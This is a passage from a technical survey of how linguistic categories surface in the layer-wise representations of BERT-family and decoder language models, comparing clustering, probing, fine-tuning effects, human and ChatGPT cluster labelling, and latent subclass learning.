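Shared letter sequences dominate the matches at BERT's starting layer, before any information has passed between words, and their number then falls from layer to layer. Suffix matches peak a little later, which Dalvi and colleagues attribute to the grammatical information that many suffixes carry. WordNet and LIWC matches, which group words by related meanings such as family relations or directions in space, are also common at the start and drop steadily after the middle layers. All four grammatical tagsets have few matches in the lower layers and many more from the middle layers upwards.

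Sajjad and colleagues found largely the same order in other 12-layer models, with matches to grammatical tagsets highest at about layers 8 to 10. Matches with chunks and CCG tags then declined towards the output, and no type of category consistently dominated the last layers. Unlike the first study, Sajjad and colleagues describe matches with suffixes as highest in the initial layers, along with letter sequences. The slightly later suffix peak in the first study may therefore depend on the model or on the rarer words in that study.

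Although capital letters are a surface property, their curve resembles those of parts of speech and semantic tags rather than peaking early like those of other surface properties, because almost all the matching clusters consist of names. The uncased BERT supports this explanation. It receives text without capitals but still has clusters that match on capital letters, so it must group names together for other reasons.

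Clusters of sentence-opening words are harder to explain. Dalvi and colleagues found them in BERT's last layers but not among its starting vectors, even though those vectors already include position. The clusters are probably missing at the start because the vectors of different words differ much more than the position vectors do, so distances there mainly reflect the word. This would not explain why the clusters appear in the last layers.

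ALBERT is the clearest exception to the general order. Its curves vary relatively little with depth, and its last layers still contain clusters of every type. Most transformers have separate weights for each layer, but ALBERT applies the same weights at every layer, which probably limits how much the layers can differ in role.

Matches with parts of speech and chunks drop sharply in the last layers of XLNet and mBERT, whereas BERT keeps many of them. Comparing only the last layers would therefore make BERT look better at grammar than XLNet, even if matches in both models peaked at similar levels in earlier layers.

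### Testing the explanations

Matches with the WordNet and LIWC word lists peak in the early layers at least partly because of how researchers assign the labels. A word gets the same labels in every context, and its vector at the embedding layer varies only with its position and segment.

Suppose a cluster at one layer contains ten occurrences each of *walk*, *run*, *march* and *hike*, and six of the 40 are nouns. All four words are on WordNet's list of motion verbs, so the cluster matches that class completely. Only 34 of the 40 tokens (85%) are verbs in context, so the cluster doesn't match even the coarse tag "verb" at a threshold of 0.90. If a higher layer separates the nouns from the verbs, both new clusters can match a part of speech. The separation doesn't improve the WordNet match, because the lookup labels the nouns as motion verbs too.

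One could measure the effect of context-dependent tags by giving every word type its most common part of speech and redrawing the curve. If the curve still rose towards the middle layers, context-dependent tags couldn't fully explain the rise. They probably don't, because many words have only one likely tag, and clusters of those words could match a part of speech at any depth.

Letter sequences probably peak in the early layers because words that share a subword start with similar averaged vectors. Let d be the typical squared distance between the vectors of two unrelated subwords. If BERT splits each of two words into two subwords, and all four are unrelated, the squared distance between the words' averages is about d/2. If the words share one subword, it cancels out and the squared distance falls to about d/4. Ward's criterion will therefore tend to merge such words early in the clustering.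 The cluster for the sequence *ace* that Sajjad and colleagues found in BERT's layer 2 looks like a result of this.

mBERT and XLM-R split words into more pieces and have many letter-sequence matches, which fits this explanation. A stricter test would include only words that the model doesn't split. If the early peak disappeared, it would be an artefact of splitting and averaging.

Input vectors in newer models also seem to group words by written form more than by grammar. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined six language models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters and found that their input vectors cluster typographic variants. A further test used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, trained for the paper, to check whether a word's ten nearest neighbours included its morphological relatives, such as *computed* for *compute*. Retrieval of these relatives stayed below 30% at the input, and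 the first two layers did not form the missing groups. However, the model was trained on only 2.5 billion tokens, and the paper cautions that larger models may form such groups early.

Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the last layers reflect the task the model was trained on. Fine-tuning allows a more direct test of this idea because it changes the task but not the architecture.

### How fine-tuning changes the curves

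Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They clustered the same text before and after fine-tuning and compared the clusters. For BERT, 52% of the clusters at the starting layer still had a counterpart after fine-tuning. The overlap shrank in deeper layers and disappeared towards the output.

The share of clusters that match a grammatical category fell in every model and for every tagset:

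| Model | Parts of speech (%) | Semantic tags (%) | Phrase chunks (%) | CCG supertags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 17.6 → 11.2 | 23.5 → 17.0 | 27.3 → 21.4 | 20.6 → 15.1 |
| XLM-R | 20.6 → 15.1 | 22.6 → 18.0 | 22.1 → 19.9 | 17.9 → 15.2 |
| ALBERT | 20.4 → 4.1 | 27.3 → 5.3 | 32.6 → 8.2 | 25.6 → 4.1 |

Fine-tuning reduced the match with linguistic categories mostly in the upper layers. In BERT's final layers, fewer than 5% of clusters still matched a part of speech, while the lower and middle layers kept many of their matching clusters. In XLM-R, some clusters from the upper layers of the original model reappeared in lower layers of the fine-tuned one, which suggests that concepts also moved between layers.

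After fine-tuning, ALBERT lost about four-fifths of its part-of-speech matches, and the rest were only in the first two layers. If two of its 13 levels had kept the 20.4% rate from before fine-tuning and the others had no matches, the average would be 3.1%, close to the reported 4.1%. The loss is probably this large because ALBERT's layers share weights, so any change to them affects every layer. In BERT, fine-tuning can adjust the upper layers and barely change the lower ones.

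The clusters that replace the grammatical ones in the upper layers are often polarised, meaning that nearly all their tokens come from positive sentences or nearly all from negative ones. Before fine-tuning, the models had only neutral clusters, so the text alone doesn't produce polarised ones. After fine-tuning, negative clusters dominated BERT's last two layers, while ALBERT had more positive clusters, starting from layer 3.

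Models fine-tuned to detect hate speech also developed clusters for toxic and non-toxic text. But Durrani and colleagues found no such clusters in models trained on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that single words often indicate sentiment or toxicity, whereas inference depends on how two sentences relate. Clusters of individual words may therefore be the wrong unit for that task.

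Other models also develop polarised clusters, which contain only positive or only negative sentences. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) found that these made up 78% of last-layer clusters in BERT, 95% in RoBERTa, 94% in XLM-R and 67% in the chat version of Llama-2.

When the new task is itself grammatical, the upper layers instead match grammatical categories more closely. The part-of-speech training that raised BERT's match to about 84% reorganised its top six layers around the tags. In Hawasly and colleagues' own part-of-speech model, the match increased up to the output. With K-Means, alignment was 58.8% at layer 10, 64.8% at layer 11 and 68.3% at layer 12. In the pre-trained models, the match with grammatical categories peaked earlier, at about layers 8 to 10.

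These results support the idea that the training task shapes the last layers, but they don't show that sentiment training erases grammar. Durrani and colleagues mention earlier studies that found no "catastrophic forgetting" of linguistic phenomena after fine-tuning, even though the upper layers changed. Both findings can be true if the vectors still contain the linguistic information but it no longer determines which vectors are close together.

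### Why probes can give a different order

Researchers used probes to locate grammar in BERT before they tried clustering. Two especially influential papers from 2019 were *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, by Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick, and a study by Nelson Liu and colleagues. In the classical pipeline, a language-processing program analyses word forms, then sentence structure, then meaning.

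Clustering and probing give fairly similar results for syntax. According to Sajjad and colleagues, Liu's team found that probes for chunks and CCG tags were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, just below the peak for clusters at layers 8 to 10.

The findings agree less about word forms and meaning. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports that earlier research on models like BERT found word morphology and local syntax in the lower layers and longer-range meaning, such as what a pronoun refers to, in the higher ones. It adds that models typically respond to violations of morphology and syntax in earlier layers than to violations of meaning. In the cluster curves, however, parts of speech peak in the upper layers, and WordNet's semantic classes peak near the input.

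Studies disagree about whether meaning appears in early or late layers mostly because they define meaning differently. WordNet classes describe what a word can mean on its own, and a model can store this in the word's starting vector, so it can be found in early layers. What a pronoun refers to depends on the rest of the text, so the model has to compute it over several layers and it appears later.

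The disagreement about word forms is due to the methods. A probe can detect a category from a small part of the vector and ignore everything else, while clustering depends on the whole distance. For example, take four tokens: *walk* as a noun and as a verb, and *talk* as a noun and as a verb. Suppose each vector has two coordinates. One is 0 for *walk* and 10 for *talk*, and the other is 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs. Here are the totals for the two possible ways to group the tokens into pairs:

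| Difference between *walk* and *talk* | Spread when grouped by word | Spread when grouped by class | Resulting clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | *walk* and *talk* |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | nouns and verbs |

If a later layer shrinks the difference between the words from 10 to 0.5 but leaves the part-of-speech coordinate unchanged, the clusters group by part of speech instead of by word. A linear probe can read the part of speech equally well in both cases. The clusters' match with parts of speech would therefore rise with depth while the probe's accuracy stayed flat.

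Something like this seems to happen in real models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, using text in six languages. Some probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and others predicted its lexeme, or base form (*walk* for *walked*). In English, linear probes were about 90–100% accurate on inflection at every layer. Their accuracy on lexemes started at 80–100% and declined with depth, most steeply in BERT and other encoders. Lexeme accuracy fell most in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

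So grammatical clusters may increase in BERT less because the model adds grammatical information than because word identity fades. But word identity may fade less than the figures suggest, because the lexeme task is harder than the inflection task. Li and Subramani point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from and that most errors involve rare words. The representation of word class also changes with depth. In Houghton and colleagues' decomposition, the part of a vector specific to a word in one class grew across the layers.

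Li and Subramani's inflection results at the input also need some caution, because the study represents a split word by its last piece, which often contains the ending. If a model splits *walked* into *walk* and *ed*, the probe can recognise the past tense from *ed* before the first layer processes it. Averaging the pieces, as the cluster studies do, would weaken this clue. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, was 0.4–0.6 for inflection, so memorising individual words can't account for the whole result.

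Selectivity for lexemes was close to zero, which Li and Subramani take to mean that surface correlations mostly explain the high accuracy in early layers. But we would expect near-zero selectivity even if these layers encoded word identity very well, because a vector that identifies the word form is enough to predict both its random control label and, in most cases, its lexeme.

### The order in decoder models

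Hawasly and colleagues provide the closest decoder equivalent of the BERT curves. They clustered representations from Llama-2-7B and its chat version at the starting layer and at layers 3, 10, 20 and 32. The chat version had a lower alignment rate than the original at the starting layer and a slightly higher one at layer 32. The paper gives exact figures only for layer 20 of the original model.

This curve can't show whether the BERT order holds. Five levels are too few to locate a peak that may lie anywhere between layers 10 and 32. More importantly, the curve includes only parts of speech, and establishing an order requires comparing at least two kinds of category, such as suffixes and CCG tags, in the same model.

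Clustering newer decoders raises another problem. Li and Subramani counted the principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) needed to account for 90% or 95% of the variation at each layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number drops to a handful in the middle layers and rises again in the very last layers. The drop coincides with extremely large values in a few coordinates. The largest values in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

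Probes still predict inflection accurately in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, but Euclidean distances there probably depend on very few coordinates. K-Means could therefore find almost no grammatical clusters in these layers, even though they encode grammar. Unless researchers first rescaled the coordinates, a drop in grammatical clusters would be weak evidence that the model represents less grammar there.

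Recent evidence about the order therefore comes mainly from other methods. Probing for syntax layer by layer is now common enough that the systematic review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) could compare 56 studies by the layers where their probes worked best.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, without using probes or clusters. For syntax, they used about 2,000 pairs of sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* and *A clever fox hid behind a bush*. For meaning, they paired sentences with paraphrases.

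Their score compares neighbourhoods. If sentence 12 is the nearest neighbour of sentence 5 among the originals, the partner of 12 should also be close to the partner of 5. For N pairs, the score is:

similarity = 1 − (sum of the neighbours' ranks in the other set) / N²

The sum includes the nearest neighbour of every sentence in both sets. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2, so the 2N ranks add up to N² and the similarity is 0. If every nearest neighbour has rank 1 in the other set, the similarity is almost 1.

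When Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by the vectors of its last six subwords placed end to end, pairs with the same syntax scored above 0.7 at every layer. When they averaged the vectors instead, which removes much of the information about word order, the scores were lower but still above 0.4. The similarity of paraphrases, by contrast, was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. The much smaller Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B gave qualitatively similar results.

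The paper describes this as partial confirmation of the classic pipeline, since syntax is visible before meaning but doesn't fade when meaning appears. However, the high score for syntax in the earliest layers may simply reflect shared function words. Sentences with the same sequence of tags often have words such as *in*, *a* or *the* in the same places, and a model can represent these sentences similarly without analysing them. Shared words are a less likely explanation for the result for meaning, because paraphrases often use different ones. That result also fits Scott and colleagues' finding that the two senses of an ambiguous word are furthest apart in a decoder's middle layers.

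Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether syntax and meaning can be separated. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same tag sequence and removed that average's direction from each sentence's vector, which greatly reduced the similarity between syntactic pairs. To remove meaning, they did the same with an average over translations into six languages. Removing the meaning direction had no significant effect on syntactic similarity, but removing the syntax direction affected similarity in meaning. Syntax and meaning therefore overlap in the vectors, even though their curves differ.

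For parts of speech, the recent results look flatter across layers than the BERT cluster curves. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, probe scores were generally stable across layers, dipping slightly in the last few, and the number of active sparse features per class rose only modestly with depth. Li and Subramani found flat accuracy for inflection in both BERT and decoders. This suggests that much of the contrast with the cluster curves comes from the difference in method rather than the change from encoders to decoders.

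The BERT-era order therefore holds only in part. Current decoders still seem to start from word form and represent sentence meaning most clearly in the middle layers, but there is little evidence that grammatical information first appears in the upper layers. It is unclear whether grammatical clusters still peak there, and standard K-Means may not be the best way to find out. *Beyond Linear Concepts* leaves isolated tokens out of its clusters, and the share of tokens that belonged to any cluster fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones. K-Means would also assign the remaining 60% of later-layer tokens to clusters, which could push otherwise uniform clusters below the threshold for a match.

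## Clusters that match no linguistic category

Sajjad and colleagues compared seven models and found that the share of clusters that matched no category on their list ranged from 27.6% in XLM-R to 56.4% in XLNet. The list includes spelling patterns and word lists as well as grammatical categories. Some of the unmatched clusters may reflect distinctions that linguists haven't described. But a cluster also counts as unmatched if only 89% of its words are adjectives, or if it mixes two tags that a grammar book would treat together.

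### What the unmatched clusters contain

Many unmatched clusters combine known categories. Sajjad and colleagues show one that contains countries and other political entities along with the related adjectives. The tagsets separate these words, since *France* is a proper noun and *French* an adjective, and the semantic tags also label places and origins differently. If a cluster contained equal numbers of both, only about 50% of its words would match any one of these tags, although its subject is obvious.

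Another of their examples contains verbs of thinking in several forms, each with its own part-of-speech tag. WordNet has a class for verbs of cognition, and a different cluster in the same study matches it, so the unmatched cluster may have missed the threshold by only a few words. Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster that mixes singular and plural nouns and spans two WordNet classes, food and plants.

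Merging the tags into coarser ones solves part of this problem. About 27% of the previously unmatched clusters in the cased BERT model then match a tag, as do between 21% and 34% in the other six models.

Other unmatched clusters have a property that people can easily name but is missing from the lists of linguistic categories. Dalvi and colleagues give the example of a cluster of compound words. The Penn Treebank has no tag for compounds and divides them among nouns, adjectives and other classes. The polarised clusters of fine-tuned models are similar, since no tagset has a category for words from negative film reviews.

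The share of clusters that match no linguistic category is a poor estimate of how many new concepts a model has learned. It includes ordinary mixtures of verb forms, but it leaves out a cluster of ice-hockey teams, which matches the tag for proper nouns even though no tagset has a category for such teams.

Finally, there are clusters that nobody can interpret. Dalvi and colleagues think it's plausible that BERT groups some words by a relation people can't understand. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm has to put every token into one of 1,000 clusters, so tokens that fit nowhere may end up together. Clustering a different sample of sentences would help to distinguish these explanations, because words that share a real relation should mostly stay together, while leftover tokens should end up in different clusters.

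### Counting combinations of tags

To find out how many clusters are combinations, Sajjad and colleagues counted the morphological categories needed to cover 90% of a cluster's words. These are evidently part-of-speech tags, because the figures for one category equal the part-of-speech alignment rates. In the cased BERT, 13% of clusters need one tag, 11% need two, 14% need three and 6% need four:

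| Model | 1 tag (%) | 2 tags (%) | 3 tags (%) | 4 tags (%) | 5 tags (%) | 6 tags (%) | Sum (%) | Overall alignment rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 17 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 42 | 43.6 |
| BERT, cased | 13 | 11 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 47 | 47.2 |
| RoBERTa | 18 | 13 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 50.1 |
| BERT, uncased | 16 | 12 | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 50.4 |
| ALBERT | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 52 | 51.6 |
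| mBERT | 26 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 65 | 66.0 |
| XLM-R | 24 | 23 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 72.4 |

Sajjad and colleagues conclude that a combination of three categories can explain most of the clusters. This is true of mBERT (60%) and XLM-R (65%), but not of the cased BERT, where up to three tags account for only 38%.

These figures may not describe unmatched clusters. For every model, they add up to nearly the same number as the overall alignment rate, and the difference could be rounding. If the count covered all clusters, there would be no reason for the two numbers to agree. More than half of the cased BERT's clusters would also need at least seven tags, which seems unlikely when a few noun, verb and adjective tags cover most of the words in the data. The count may therefore include only clusters that already match something, such as a suffix or a WordNet class, grouped by the number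 of tags they contain. In that case, it provides no evidence about the unmatched ones.

Even if the count does cover all clusters, a match with several tags proves less than a match with one. Suppose the six most common tags have 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the tokens. If someone draws 20 tokens at random, the probability that at least 18 have one of the allowed tags rises quickly with the number of tags:

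| Tags allowed | Their share of all tokens | Probability of a chance match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.00000004 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.21 |
| 6 | 85% | 0.40 |

The real probabilities are higher because any combination of tags counts, not only the most common ones. The 48 tags form 1,128 pairs and 17,296 sets of three.

The count also treats all combinations alike. Three forms of the same verbs make a sensible group, but plural nouns, past-tense verbs and numbers together probably don't. It would be more informative to count only combinations that linguists already recognise, and compare the result with the same count after shuffling the tags among the words.

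### Asking people what the clusters mean

Dalvi and colleagues took a more direct approach and had people annotate 279 clusters, chosen at random from the 1,000 in BERT's last layer. Annotating every layer would have cost too much. Annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, and could read the sentences the words came from. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform, which also offers a web search for unfamiliar words and suggests labels from the automatic matches.

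Annotators answered two questions. The first was whether the cluster is meaningful ("yes", "no" or "don't know or can't judge"). After a "yes", the annotator chose an existing label or wrote a new one. The list of labels started empty and grew from round to round. Labels run from general to specific, as in *semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey*, and a cluster can have several. The second question was whether the cluster would form a meaningful group with its sibling in the tree.

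Three annotators judged the clusters, though Alam and colleagues mention six linguists. After disagreements were resolved in a consolidation step, 243 clusters (87.1%) were classed as meaningful and 36 (12.9%) as not meaningful.

The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed share of agreement. Pₑ is the share expected if people answered at random but gave each answer as often as in the actual data, so it equals the sum of the answers' squared shares. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

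Kappa (κ) was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, which Dalvi and colleagues call substantial. Observed agreement on the first question was 91.7%, but if 88% of all answers are "yes", two people who answer at random at that rate agree 0.88² + 0.12² = 78.9% of the time, so κ is (0.917 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.61. People agreed less often on the second question (82.1%), but κ is slightly higher because the answers were more mixed, and the reported κ implies chance agreement of only about 50%.

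These figures probably overstate how well the annotators agreed with one another, because they compare each annotator with the consolidated answer, which depends on the annotators' own answers. If the consolidated answer was always the majority's, each annotator differed from the majority on about 8.3% of clusters, so one of the three disagreed with the other two on about 25% of clusters. Any two annotators would then agree on about 83% of clusters, with a κ of only about 0.2. If the consolidation sometimes overruled the majority, the true κ is higher.

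Neither figure measures whether people would choose the same name for a cluster, and some of the names fit poorly. Dalvi and colleagues list *Leopard*, *Snakes* and *Spider* under "land animal", but also *Jaws*, *Paw* and *Sumatran*. A label for activism and demonstrations reasonably covers *Attackers* and *Clashes*, but it also covers *Counterfeiting*.

The name given to a cluster can also affect the conclusions drawn from it. One cluster contains *Moms*, *Granny* and *Aunt* together with *Maid*, *Nanny* and *housekeeper*. Dalvi and colleagues call it "feminine roles" and treat it as a sign of gender bias, partly because it includes *housekeeping* from a sentence about welfare staff that mentions no women. But "home and family" would also fit most of these words and not suggest bias. Checking whether words such as *Dads* and *butler* are in the same cluster could help decide between the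 names.

### Why so few labels are grammatical

The annotators produced 174 different labels: 152 semantic, 11 lexical (about the written form of words), 10 morphological and one syntactic. (An appendix gives the total as 183.) These counts seem to understate the role of grammar in BERT's last layer, since the automatic comparison found that 30% of the clusters in that layer match a part-of-speech tag, and 50% match a coarse one.

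Both results can be true because the first is a count of labels and the second is a count of clusters. The annotators needed only one label for all the clusters of adverbs, while 29 of the semantic labels are for geographical or linguistic origin, such as Polynesia and Switzerland. Meaning allows many more distinctions than grammar does, so there would be more semantic labels even if half the clusters were purely grammatical.

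Many clusters also follow both grammar and meaning. A cluster of German surnames contains only proper nouns, but "German surname" is a more informative description. BERT's last layer seems to keep many word classes apart and divide them further by subject. Grammar would then organise the clusters at a broad level, though most of the labels describe the finer divisions.

The annotation procedure favoured semantic labels too. Annotators had instructions to focus on meaning first, then syntax, then anything else. A word cloud also makes a shared topic easy to see but hides a word's role in its sentence. Someone looking at *report*, *house* and *idea* can't tell that each was the last word of a noun phrase without reading the sentences. The only syntactic label is for words that begin a sentence, which are easy to notice because they are capitalised.

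The automatic matches suggest that the annotators missed some syntax. In this layer, 8.7% of clusters match a CCG supertag and 6.3% match a phrase chunk. If the sample of 279 clusters was typical, about 24 of them match a supertag and 18 match a chunk, with some overlap, but no label describes either property. The ten morphological labels also omit past-tense verbs and participles, though they include third-person singular verbs.

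The clusters also contained no closed-class words, such as determiners. For these reasons, the labels are better evidence of what BERT's clusters are about than of how closely they match grammatical categories.

### Extending the labels to a million words

The annotated clusters cover only words from the original sample. To build a larger dataset for other researchers, Dalvi and colleagues searched 2 million unused news sentences for more tokens that belong to the same clusters.

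The first method, assigning each token to the nearest cluster centre, failed because the clusters have irregular shapes. For example, suppose one cluster extends along a line from 0 to 10 and another from 11 to 13, so their centres are at 5 and 12. A new token at 9 lies inside the first cluster, but it is 4 away from that cluster's centre and 3 away from the other's, so the rule assigns it to the wrong cluster. The rule always puts the boundary halfway between the centres, here at 8.5, regardless of how far each cluster extends.

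They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which works like a linear probe but predicts a token's cluster instead of a grammatical label. Training can shift and tilt the boundary between any two clusters to fit the data. In the example, it can move the boundary to about 10.5, between the two clusters. Each boundary is still flat, as it is with the nearest-centre rule, so the classifier can't follow every irregular shape.

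Trained on 90% of the annotated data, the classifier reached 75% precision on the rest, so about a quarter of its assignments were wrong. To reduce the errors, Dalvi and colleagues kept only assignments with a probability of at least 0.97. The resulting dataset, BERT ConceptNet, has 997,195 labelled tokens, an average of 5,731 per label. The new text contained roughly 40 million tokens, assuming about 20 per sentence, so only about one in 40 received a label.

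They give no precision for the assignments above the threshold. It is presumably well over 75%, but a classifier's confidence can be too high, especially for tokens unlike those it was trained on. This classifier was trained on the annotated clusters, and most of BERT's 1,000 clusters had no annotation. For a token from an unannotated cluster, none of the classifier's labels is correct, so the token stays out of the dataset only if the classifier's confidence is below the threshold.

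The dataset's clusters also vary widely in size. One cluster of adverbs ending in *-ly* has 75,166 tokens, while a cluster of fictional people has 114 tokens of five word types. Researchers who train on the dataset would do better to set a minimum size for each category than to rely on the average size.

In a preliminary test, Dalvi and colleagues used the data to look for the neurons (single coordinates of BERT's vectors) associated with a category. They needed 19 neurons for Muslim names and 74 for the broader semantic tag for persons. They take this as a sign that narrow categories can reveal specialised neurons. But the two counts come from different datasets, so the narrower category may not be the only reason for the lower number.

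### Names from language models

Annotating 279 clusters took several people, and a 12-layer model has 13,000 if its 12 layers and the embedding layer are each divided into 1,000. In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) therefore asked ChatGPT to label each cluster from its words. They published a dataset of 39,000 clusters labeled this way.

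Human judges found 90.7% of ChatGPT's labels for clusters from the BERT ConceptNet dataset acceptable, with a kappa of 0.71. They rated 75.1% of the acceptable labels accurate, so about 68% of all the labels were both acceptable and accurate. In 75.5% of cases, they considered ChatGPT's label at least as good as the human one. But accepting a name is easier than thinking of it independently, so these figures don't measure how often people would have chosen the same name.

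ChatGPT also gave names to 21 of 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable. It may have recognised real connections, for instance between little-known place names. But language models readily produce a plausible name for almost any list of words. Giving ChatGPT random lists of the same length would show how often it names a group of unrelated words.

Mousi and colleagues identify several problems with using ChatGPT to name clusters. It gave a cluster of third-person singular verbs a topical name and missed the grammatical form. Content filters blocked some lists with offensive words. ChatGPT also sometimes lacked context because it saw the words without their sentences. For example, BERT's separate clusters for percentages and sums of money would look like two similar lists of decimal numbers. Current models are much more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023 and probably miss grammatical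 forms less often, but they would still lack this context if given only the words.

The later prompt for *PlausiFyer*, the naming step in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, addresses two of these problems. It lists semantic, structural, lexical and topical relations, so grammar is among the options. For tasks that label individual words, it also includes one sentence with the word highlighted. However, the model then has to name the most prominent relation, and for a cluster of past-tense verbs about crime, it is likely to choose crime.

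Since then, most work on automatic naming has moved from clusters to single neurons and sparse features. Feldhus and Kopf survey this work in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) and report that the names are often too broad and depend heavily on the prompt and the model that writes them. They also ask whether language models tend to identify simple concepts, such as city names, and miss relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement. If so, automatic names would underrepresent grammar for much the same reason that word clouds do.

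One common test of a name is simulation. A second language model is given a neuron's name and a text, and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each word. The score measures how well these predictions correlate with the real values. In an early study from OpenAI that Feldhus and Kopf cite, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so clusters might score higher. Scores may also reflect how good the second model is at predicting responses, not just how accurate the name is.

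A simpler version for clusters would be to show a model a cluster's name and a new word in its sentence, and ask whether the word belongs to the cluster. This would detect names that are too broad, because the model would accept many words from other clusters. If a cluster of only past-tense verbs is named "verbs", the model would wrongly accept *walks*.

Researchers can also name concepts before looking at any clusters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) introduces Atlas, a system that tags short passages with free-form words or phrases, merges these tags into a standard list, and trains a model to apply the list to any text. The paper used Atlas to label 1.5 trillion tokens with more than 33,000 concepts from fields such as science, medicine and law, and tested whether people find the concepts meaningful. Atlas labels text, not clusters, but researchers could use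 such a list as a very large tagset. Many clusters that people can name but no tagset contains would then probably match a concept. With 33,000 categories, more clusters would also match by chance, so the comparison would need a baseline of random word groups.

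## Learning categories with a classifier or a sequence model

Clustering by distance groups words by whatever varies most in their vectors, which is often word identity or topic. A small model trained on the vectors can learn to use some parts of them and ignore others, so it may find categories that clustering misses. But training needs an objective, and researchers may choose it or related settings using the labels the method is supposed to do without.

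### Subclasses behind a yes-or-no question

In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity (a person, place, date and so on). The classifier computes every "yes" from N unnamed subclasses, a method they call latent subclass learning.

An ordinary yes-or-no classifier computes one score from a vector x. This one has a weight vector wᵢ for each subclass, so it computes N scores, sᵢ = wᵢ · x, and combines them:

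P(yes) = Σ exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(sᵢ))

If a phrase scores 2, 0 and −1 on three subclasses, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1 and 0.37. These sum to 8.76, so the probability of "yes" is 8.76/(1 + 8.76) = 0.90. The first subclass accounts for 84% of the sum, so the model assigns the phrase to that subclass. The training labels are only "yes" or "no" and don't indicate whether an entity is a person or a date.

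Nothing so far stops the classifier from putting every entity into one subclass. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training loss:

loss = error on the question + α × [log N − H(average assignment)] + β × [average H(assignment)]

H is entropy, and a phrase's assignment is its set of shares in the N subclasses. The α term is lowest when a batch of phrases, taken together, uses all subclasses equally. The β term is lowest when each phrase belongs clearly to one subclass.

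To compare the subclasses with gold labels (those assigned by annotators), they used a score called B-cubed. For each phrase, precision is the share of its subclass that has the same gold label, and recall is the share of phrases with that label that are in its subclass. The score averages each over all phrases and combines the averages into an F1. These are the results for named entities with the 24-layer BERT and 32 subclasses:

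| Added terms | Effective number of subclasses in use | Subclasses per phrase | F1 against gold labels | Accuracy on the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 1.45 | 0.41 | 96 |
| α only | 4.78 | 31.23 | 0.27 | 96 |
| β only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 93 |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 88 |

With the α term alone, the classifier spread each phrase over nearly all 32 subclasses, so it used them equally but didn't sort the phrases into groups. With the β term alone, it put every phrase in the same subclass. Only the combination produced several distinct groups, with some loss of accuracy. A classifier trained directly on the gold labels reached an F1 of 0.87.

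The main experiments covered four questions: whether a noun phrase is an entity, whether a stretch of text is a syntactic phrase, whether one word depends grammatically on another, and whether a phrase has a role in the event a verb describes. The baseline used only BERT's starting vectors, which carry no context:

| Question | F1, starting vectors | F1, ELMo | F1, BERT | Effective subclasses, BERT | Effective gold labels |
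|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| Syntactic phrases | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Dependencies | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 11.2 | 22.9 |
| Semantic roles | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 18.7 | 8.7 |

For phrases and semantic roles, the baseline's B-cubed F1 is about as high as BERT's. This is partly because B-cubed gives perfect recall when everything is in one group, and for phrases the baseline used only about 1.5 effective subclasses. Michael and colleagues rely on a chance-corrected measure of which gold labels share a subclass, and by that measure the baseline's groups had almost no relation to the gold labels. The F1 scores alone would support their claim only for entities and dependencies.

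ELMo separated people from other entities with an F1 of 0.81, while BERT scored 0.48 because it grouped people with places and nationalities. BERT did better on dates, scoring 0.70 to ELMo's 0.38. Neither model separated events, laws or languages, scoring at most 0.03 on each. Both grouped numbers up to about seven with ordinals such as *third* and kept larger numbers apart, whereas the gold labels separate cardinals from ordinals.

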